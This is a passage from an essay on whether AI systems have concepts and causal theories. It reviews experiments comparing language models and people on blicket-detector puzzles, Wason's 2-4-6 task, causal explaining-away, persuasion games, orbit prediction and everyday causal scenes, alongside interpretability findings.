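The programming language memo, which Chandra and colleagues treat as a model of the typical adult's theory of mind, shows how this works. Suppose we want to model what Alice will think when she sees Bob open a cupboard. We start with facts that aren't part of any theory of mind: the tea is in the left cupboard, the coffee is in the right one, and Bob is equally likely to want either. Next we specify that Bob knows where things are, and that he chooses the cupboard that he thinks holds what he wants, with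 a 10% chance of a slip. Then we add Alice, who knows all this and sees him open the left cupboard. The computer can now use Bayes' rule to work out how sure she should be that Bob wants tea:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose Alice swapped the tea and the coffee while Bob was out. We have to change the facts about the cupboards and specify that Bob still believes the old ones. Alice should still be 90% sure that he wants tea, but expect him to find coffee. If Carol is wondering what Alice thinks, we can put the whole model inside a model of Carol. None of this requires changing the language.

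They also use a simpler version of the language to represent the theory of a three-year-old who can't yet understand false beliefs. In our example, such a theory doesn't separate what Bob thinks is in the cupboard from what is really there, so after the swap it would lead Alice to conclude that Bob probably wants coffee. The difference between the two languages shows exactly what the child still has to learn.

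But people wrote both memo and the programs in it. The language handles hidden causes and carries general rules to new cases very well, but it cannot detect that its own theory is wrong. To do that, a system has to find its own programs. Bayesian Program Learning, which Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 2015, finds its own programs in a small domain. Given a single example of an unfamiliar handwritten character, it infers a sequence of pen strokes that could have produced the character. It can then use this program to recognise the character in other people's handwriting or to write new examples. Parab reports that its accuracy matched people's on a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems.

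The strokes are hidden causes of the image, so this is a modest example of a concept that contains a causal model. But the researchers supplied the kinds of stroke and the ways of joining them. People also use a richer set of relations between strokes than the model does, and can work out from several examples that the bar across a 7 is optional. A theory of illness would need far more building blocks, and a machine searching for one would risk getting stuck in the same ways a child does.

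### Is passing the tests enough?

A machine that passed all six tests might have concepts like ours, or it might only behave as if it did. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that seems intelligent but only looks up its replies in an enormous table. Few people would say that it understands anything. The machine that looks up its bets on vesks is a small version of Block's, and it satisfies Richens and Everitt's theorem, so even perfect decisions don't rule out a lookup table.

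No real machine could store a table that big. But Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think the problem has a practical version. A language model might succeed at a wide range of tasks by grasping a few principles or by using many shallow shortcuts, and we couldn't tell which from its success alone. They therefore look at what researchers have found inside these models. They take understanding to consist in seeing connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding.

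A model with conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The pattern must therefore help produce the model's answers.

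Understanding the state of the world means connecting such features into facts and keeping those facts up to date. Researchers trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, and the researchers could tell from its internal activity which squares each player held. When they altered this internal record, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

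Beckmann and Queloz use the term "principled understanding" for cases where a model finds a rule that unifies many facts. For example, one network learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and got new ones wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new sums right because it had learned to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle.

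The Othello experiment is a good answer to the objection that finding a pattern inside a network doesn't show that the network represents anything. A weather model's numbers contain the jet stream, but nobody thinks the model understands jet streams. In the Othello experiment, however, researchers changed the network's record of the board, and its moves changed to match. That record is still far from a folk theory, because it describes the board without explaining it, and arithmetic doesn't involve causes. The evidence shows that networks can develop the sort of internal organisation that a theory would need, but not that any of them has a theory of illness.

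Beckmann and Queloz also stress that these mechanisms work alongside much cruder ones. To add 36 and 59, one version of Claude combined a rough estimate of the total with separate calculations of the final digits. In logic problems, researchers have found a mechanism that correctly follows the form of the argument, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the sentences sound can outweigh it. So a model can contain the right mechanism and still give the wrong answer. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models can understand some things, but that this understanding doesn't warrant the trust we give to people, who can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a lot.

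People's everyday explanations of moving objects often don't fit together, so if a mixture of theory and shortcuts disqualified a machine, it would also disqualify most people's concept of force. We can reasonably require only that the machine's success with a particular concept depend mainly on something inside it that represents causes. Success on tests with invented objects and new interventions is good evidence of this, since shortcuts learned from familiar cases should often fail on them. Looking inside the machine is most useful when we can't be sure that the test was new to it.

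This standard doesn't require a machine to divide up the world as people do. Beckmann and Queloz think we need ideas of understanding that don't depend on how humans achieve it, and Lange and Kording's work suggests one way a machine's concepts might differ from ours. They point out that when a vase breaks, we say the cat knocked it off the shelf, though we could give an equally true account of cracks spreading through many molecules. We prefer the first explanation because we can do something about the cat. Other causes might be more useful to a machine with different senses and goals. It could group patients by illness in a way no doctor would, and still explain their symptoms and predict what would cure them.

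On the theory account, that would be a real concept, but whether it would be a concept of illness depends on what it refers to. If the machine learned the word "illness" from people and applied it to the same conditions they do, it could disagree with a doctor about what illness is, just as the girl and her brother can disagree about spiders.

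## How do current AI systems do on these tests?

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six language models the same causal puzzle. It used a blicket detector renamed the "nexiom machine", which made it harder to recognise. Two of the four objects were nexioms. Under the one-block rule, either nexiom could activate the machine, and under the two-block rule, both were needed at once. Players could test any combination of objects and stop whenever they wanted. They then had to identify the nexioms and choose between the two rules.

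For each rule, 51 adults played once and each model played 24 games. The table shows how often they got both the objects and the rule right.

| | Two-block rule | One-block rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 4% | 46% |

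GPT-5 (August 2025) did better than the adults under both rules. Its 24 games were six set-ups played four times each, so they are weaker evidence than games from 24 separate people would be. It was also about as efficient as the adults, averaging 10.4 tests in the two-block games it solved, compared with 11.2 for the adults who succeeded. Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the "top" humans, but they picked those people for getting everything right, so no model could have beaten their score.

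The adults did surprisingly well, given that adults are supposed to overlook the two-block rule. Samiei and colleagues think this is because the adults chose their own tests. Under the two-block rule, 69% of these players found the right objects, compared with 45% of adults who only watched a player's tests. Listing both rules on the answer sheet probably helped too, since even among those who only watched, 69% chose the two-block rule when it was correct.

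A year earlier, models had looked much worse. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the blicket detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the two-block rule than the one-block rule. A program that always picked the most informative test solved both kinds of game every time, so the two-block rule wasn't harder in itself.

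GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which four-year-olds had outdone adults. After seeing evidence for the two-block rule, most of the models, like the adults, didn't apply it to new blocks. They suspect that the models learned this bias from text written mostly by adults. That is plausible, though they didn't trace the bias to any particular text.

### Poor tests or poor reasoning?

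A model can lose a game like this because it lacks some causal knowledge, runs uninformative tests, or fails to revise a hypothesis that the tests have contradicted. These failures need different remedies, and a score alone doesn't distinguish them.

GX-Chen and colleagues examined how well models choose tests separately from how well they reason about the results. With eight objects and two rules, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible explanations, and the researchers counted how many were left after each action. The models eliminated explanations more slowly than the ideal program, and some at times did worse than a player acting at random. The researchers then gave the models a record of the ideal program's tests and asked only for the answer. Every model improved under the two-block rule, so bad testing had been part of the problem. Only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score,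 so the others were also bad at inference. When Samiei and colleagues made DeepSeek's reasoning model (perhaps a different version) run its own tests, it solved a third of the two-block games.

The most effective remedy suggests that the models could represent the two-block rule all along. GX-Chen and colleagues had a model propose many explanations, treated each one as equally likely, and told the model to choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough explanations on the list, the gap between the two rules disappeared. This is what we would expect if the models, like the adults, had started out giving the two-block rule a very low probability.

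Another way to test badly is to look only for confirmation. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Somebody who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes". They could keep proposing triples like this without learning that the rule is just "any increasing numbers". If they tried 3, 7, 8, which their own rule forbids, they would also hear "yes" and learn that their rule was wrong.

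Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven models 80 games of this sort, with various hidden rules and up to 45 turns. They divided the number of tests that did not fit the model's current guess by the number that did. In Wason's study, the 6 people out of 29 whose first announced rule was correct had a ratio of 1.79, and the rest had 0.24. All eleven models had ratios below 1, so they mostly ran tests that fit their guesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.66 and found the rule in 73% of games. GPT-4o had 0.25 and found it in 11%. Of Wason's 29 people, 21 (72%) eventually found the rule, though they were all given the same one and had 45 minutes.

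Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but better models might simply do better on both measures. Qwen3-32B's results give another reason to doubt the link. When the researchers let it reason at length before answering, its success rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Jhaveri and colleagues also acknowledge that a test that fits a guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower.

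Their experiments with prompts are better evidence because the researchers changed how the models tested their hypotheses. The prompts described two techniques that help people, one of which is to try a triple that reverses a property of the last one. Among the six models that reason at length, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Models that the researchers trained to test in this way also did better on blicket games. So a good part of the failure came from the models' choice of tests, and a sentence or two of advice could partly correct it.

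### When the rule changes

The earliest of these comparisons, *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), found that the language model LaMDA did worse on causal reasoning than on anything else tested and was largely unable to keep track of which blocks had set off a blicket detector. The paper suggested that this kind of learning might need real exploration and not just language.

Later models have done better than that. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard blicket game with five objects, whether the machine needed one blicket or all of them. The instructions mentioned both kinds of rule, though, so Claude didn't have to come up with the harder one.

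The researchers, who work at the company Amigo AI, then made the game harder by changing the rule without warning. At first, objects A and B together set off the machine. After it had gone off three times, A and B stopped working, and C alone set it off. In 81 of 110 games, Claude kept testing long enough to see evidence of the change, and it found the new rule in 79 of them. In 12 games, it answered just as the rule changed, so its answer was wrong, but it had seen no evidence of the change.

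In a harder version, the new rule required C, D and E together. Claude saw evidence of the change in 30 of 50 games and was right in 22 of those. It never gave the old rule in those 30 games. In the eight it got wrong, it named all five objects. Putting all five on the machine does set it off, but Claude hadn't tested enough smaller sets to find out which objects were unnecessary.

A simple procedure mostly fixed this. When instructed to test single objects, then combinations, then review the evidence and verify its answer, Claude was right in 31 of the 33 games in which it had seen the change. But the procedure also made Claude more likely to stop at the wrong moment, until the researchers added a second program that checked for signs of a change and alerted it.

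Claude did worse when it had to consider something that the instructions hadn't mentioned. If the right objects worked only 70% of the time, it solved 77% of games. If they worked only when it placed them in a certain order, it solved 20% in one version, but another version was easy for it. These look like failures to think of a new kind of cause, or to repeat a test often enough. Alderete and colleagues didn't test human players, so we can't tell whether people would do better.

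Claude had also held these beliefs for only a few dozen moves, much as the preschoolers had known about "starters" for only a few minutes. A child who discovers that a machine's rule can change will probably be suspicious of the next machine, but Claude could not carry that suspicion into the next game because the researchers reset its memory after each one.

### Reasoning from a description

People also learn about causes by being told, and a model may answer questions about causes well just by remembering what it has read. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on questions about causes and effects, written from news published after the models' training data ended. All four did worse on these than on older sets of questions. Claude 3 Opus got less than 70% right on the hard version, and the smallest model got about half. Chi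 and colleagues conclude that such models mostly retrieve causal facts rather than work them out. But the drop has other possible explanations, because the new questions differed from the old ones in more than their date, and the hard version deliberately included misleading causes.

A better test uses causal links that the model can't have read about, and asks questions on which remembering and reasoning should give different answers. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, used descriptions with two causes of one effect:

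urbanization → social mobility ← low interest in religion

Some questions, for example, described a society with high mobility and low interest in religion, and asked how likely it was to be highly urbanized. Low interest in religion explains the mobility, so urbanization should seem less likely than it would in a religious society with the same mobility. Judging by association would lead to the opposite answer, because all three features go together. The description also presents low interest in religion and urbanization as independent causes of mobility, so if nothing is known about mobility, learning about religion should not change a judgment about urbanization.

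The researchers gave four models 11 questions of this kind and compared their answers with those of 48 students at New York University. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus let one cause explain away the other, and did so more strongly than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro wrongly judged that one cause made the other more likely. These two also treated the independent causes as connected, even more than the students did. Claude came closest to treating them as independent.

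It is harder to say whether GPT-4o reasoned better than the students, because the description doesn't specify how strong the causes are or whether anything else produces mobility, so there is no single right answer. Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal model to the students' answers and to GPT-4o's. On average, the students' fitted values imply a 23% chance of high mobility with neither cause present, 71% with one and 95% with both. GPT-4o's imply 1%, 68% and nearly 100%. The students seem to have allowed for causes that the description didn't mention, and GPT-4o hardly did.

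This affects how much explaining away we should expect. The students' values also imply that 53% of societies are highly urbanized. For a society with high mobility but strong religion, Bayes' rule then gives the chance of urbanization as

(0.71 × 0.53) / (0.71 × 0.53 + 0.23 × 0.47) ≈ 78%

By the students' own assumptions, the chance should fall by 18 points, from 78% to 60%, if interest in religion is low. Their judgments fell by only about 10 points, so they explained away too little. With GPT-4o's values, the chance falls from 97% to 51%. Most of the difference between the 18-point and 46-point falls comes from what the students and GPT-4o assumed about unmentioned causes, and the students' assumption is arguably more sensible for societies.

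*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) repeated the comparison with more than 20 models and the same students' answers. Most of the models explained away more strongly than the students and treated independent causes as independent. The researchers also added irrelevant sentences and replaced words such as "urbanization" with random strings of characters, so that the models could not rely on remembered knowledge about them. Some models became erratic, but asking them to reason step by step usually helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same pattern of answers in every condition, whereas an earlier Gemini had been the least consistent of the four models in the first study.

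For graphs of this shape, the better models apply a causal model to new material, and in one respect they follow its rules more closely than people do. The students saw only the original wording, so we don't know how people would do with the random strings. Neither study asked the models to classify anything, as Rehder asked students to do after teaching them about Lake Victoria shrimp. The results are about causal reasoning, which is only part of what the theory account says concepts involve.

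### Asking what somebody wants

People use the causal beliefs of folk psychology in nearly every conversation, because changing somebody's mind means intervening on what they believe. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a game around this kind of intervention. A persuader has to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The target knows five of nine facts about the proposals. If it learns two particular facts, it will choose the persuader's favourite, but if it learns everything, it will choose something else. The persuader therefore needs to find out what the target knows and wants before deciding what to tell it.

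The target in the main experiment was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and ignored rhetoric. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 played 200 games in which the target's knowledge and wishes were hidden and 200 in which they were visible. The researchers compared it with 124 people who had played about as many games.

| Games won | Target's mind hidden | Target's mind shown |
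|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

o3 was three times as successful as people when it could see what the target knew and wanted, but when it had to ask, it did no better than a player who revealed facts at random. In the games where it had to ask, o3 tended to start revealing facts before it knew enough. It asked 4.7 questions on average and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 and revealed 2.5.

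Moore and colleagues infer from this that o3 only associates mental states with behaviour, whereas people also understand them as causes. Their results fit a milder conclusion at least as well. To win a game when all the information was visible, o3 had to work out which facts would change the target's choice and which would work against that change, and this is a prediction about an intervention. It failed at collecting the information it needed. The researchers also mention poor planning and an unhelpful target as other possible explanations.

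When real people played the target, following wishes the researchers had assigned them, o3 won 51% of the hidden games and human persuaders won 34%. Real people volunteer information and respond to rhetoric, so o3 could persuade them without first finding out much about them. However, the researchers had to discard more than half of these games, mostly because the targets hadn't followed their assigned wishes to begin with.

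Models have done better in games with frequent feedback. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and 184 people played a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs of increasing sophistication. The simplest program didn't reason about the player, while the other two tried to anticipate the player's moves, one more deeply than the other. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent, and it outperformed people. However, people had three seconds to choose and had to remember the earlier rounds, which GPT-5 could read in its prompt.

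In another game, where an employee decides whether to shirk and an employer whether to check, GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 did much worse until the researchers had it predict the employer's choice first, which raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, level with people. Better insight into the employer can't fully explain this gain, because the same change also helped a Gemini model whose predictions were worse than chance. The gain therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could already reason about the employer and just needed a reminder.

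### Orbits without gravity

In all these tests, the researchers described the possible causes or let the model experiment. A harder question is whether a system that only learns to predict will discover the causes on its own. Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) using planets, whose movements have a known explanation. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict orbits, and it learned to predict them very accurately.

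Newton explained orbits by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If a planet were twice as far from the sun, the force on it would be a quarter as strong. Vafa and colleagues gave the network a few examples of forces and tested how it extrapolated. If it had learned something like Newton's theory while predicting orbits, those examples should have been enough. The forces it predicted were wrong, and the best formula the researchers found to describe them made no physical sense.

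*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why this happened, compares the network's achievement with Johannes Kepler's. Kepler described the shapes of orbits correctly without knowing what produced them. His description is good enough for predicting where Mars will be next month, but it is much less help in working out what would happen to Mars if the sun lost half its mass. According to the paper, the forces failed to appear even in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, the small units into which such networks divide their data.

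The experiment is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a theory. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have read Newton's law many times and can learn from text about people's experiments. The standard is also high, since people watched the planets for thousands of years before anybody thought of universal gravitation, and folk physics still isn't Newtonian. Vafa and colleagues do have a practical reason to care about the difference between prediction and theory, because networks that did better on their test also learned related tasks better.

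### Are people any different?

Researchers often take a model's sensitivity to irrelevant details as a sign that it is matching patterns instead of using a theory. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, applied the same standard to people. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes with two possible endings. In one scene, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove.

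People chose the intended answer 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. Small changes that shouldn't matter greatly affected people's accuracy. They answered correctly 79% of the time when coffee was on the table, but less than 1% of the time when it was stew. Another 70 people saw some questions twice and tended to repeat their mistakes, so inattention doesn't explain this. Many of the same scenes were also difficult for the models. Gemma 4 12B, a small model that scored 61%, matched people best. Its results correlated at 0.89 with people's across the types of scene.

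Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads responded mainly to the relation in a scene, such as whether the painting was north or south of Ali, and others mainly to the scene's content, such as whether the thing to the north was a painting or a mountain. Switching off the content heads made Gemma's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

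They conclude that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. This weakens the popular argument that a model has no causal understanding if it has trouble with the stew example, because by that standard most of the people in the study have none either. The conclusion also fits diSessa's view of folk physics as a collection of fragments.

The evidence is weaker against the claim that people have causal theories at all. Someone who reads that Ali turned on the stove may reasonably assume that the writer mentioned it for a reason, and imagine that the stew is about to be heated. That reader has a good theory of stoves but has filled in the story wrongly. The experiment with attention heads also mainly measured how closely the model resembled people, including their mistakes. The most accurate models resembled people less, so whatever lets them avoid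 these mistakes may depend more on the relation heads. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the models contain abstract representations and that people can form causal models when they step back and think.

### Proofs and research

Mathematics provides strong evidence that models do more than repeat what they have read. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, a result that no training text contained.

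Mathematics doesn't involve causes, so none of this is direct evidence of folk theories. It does show that AI systems can search an enormous space of possibilities for something new, which is what a child has to do to replace a theory. But the search is easier in mathematics because somebody else has usually stated the problem precisely, all the necessary information is available, and a system can often check whether a step is valid.

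Ordinary research comes with much less of this help. A model that knows many facts could still do research badly by settling for its first idea, much as Claude named all five objects without testing enough smaller sets.

Revising the work could be even harder. Claude changed its hypothesis after the blicket detector stayed dark, which signaled that the hypothesis was wrong. A mediocre research report gives no such signal, so the model that wrote it has to identify on its own that something is missing.
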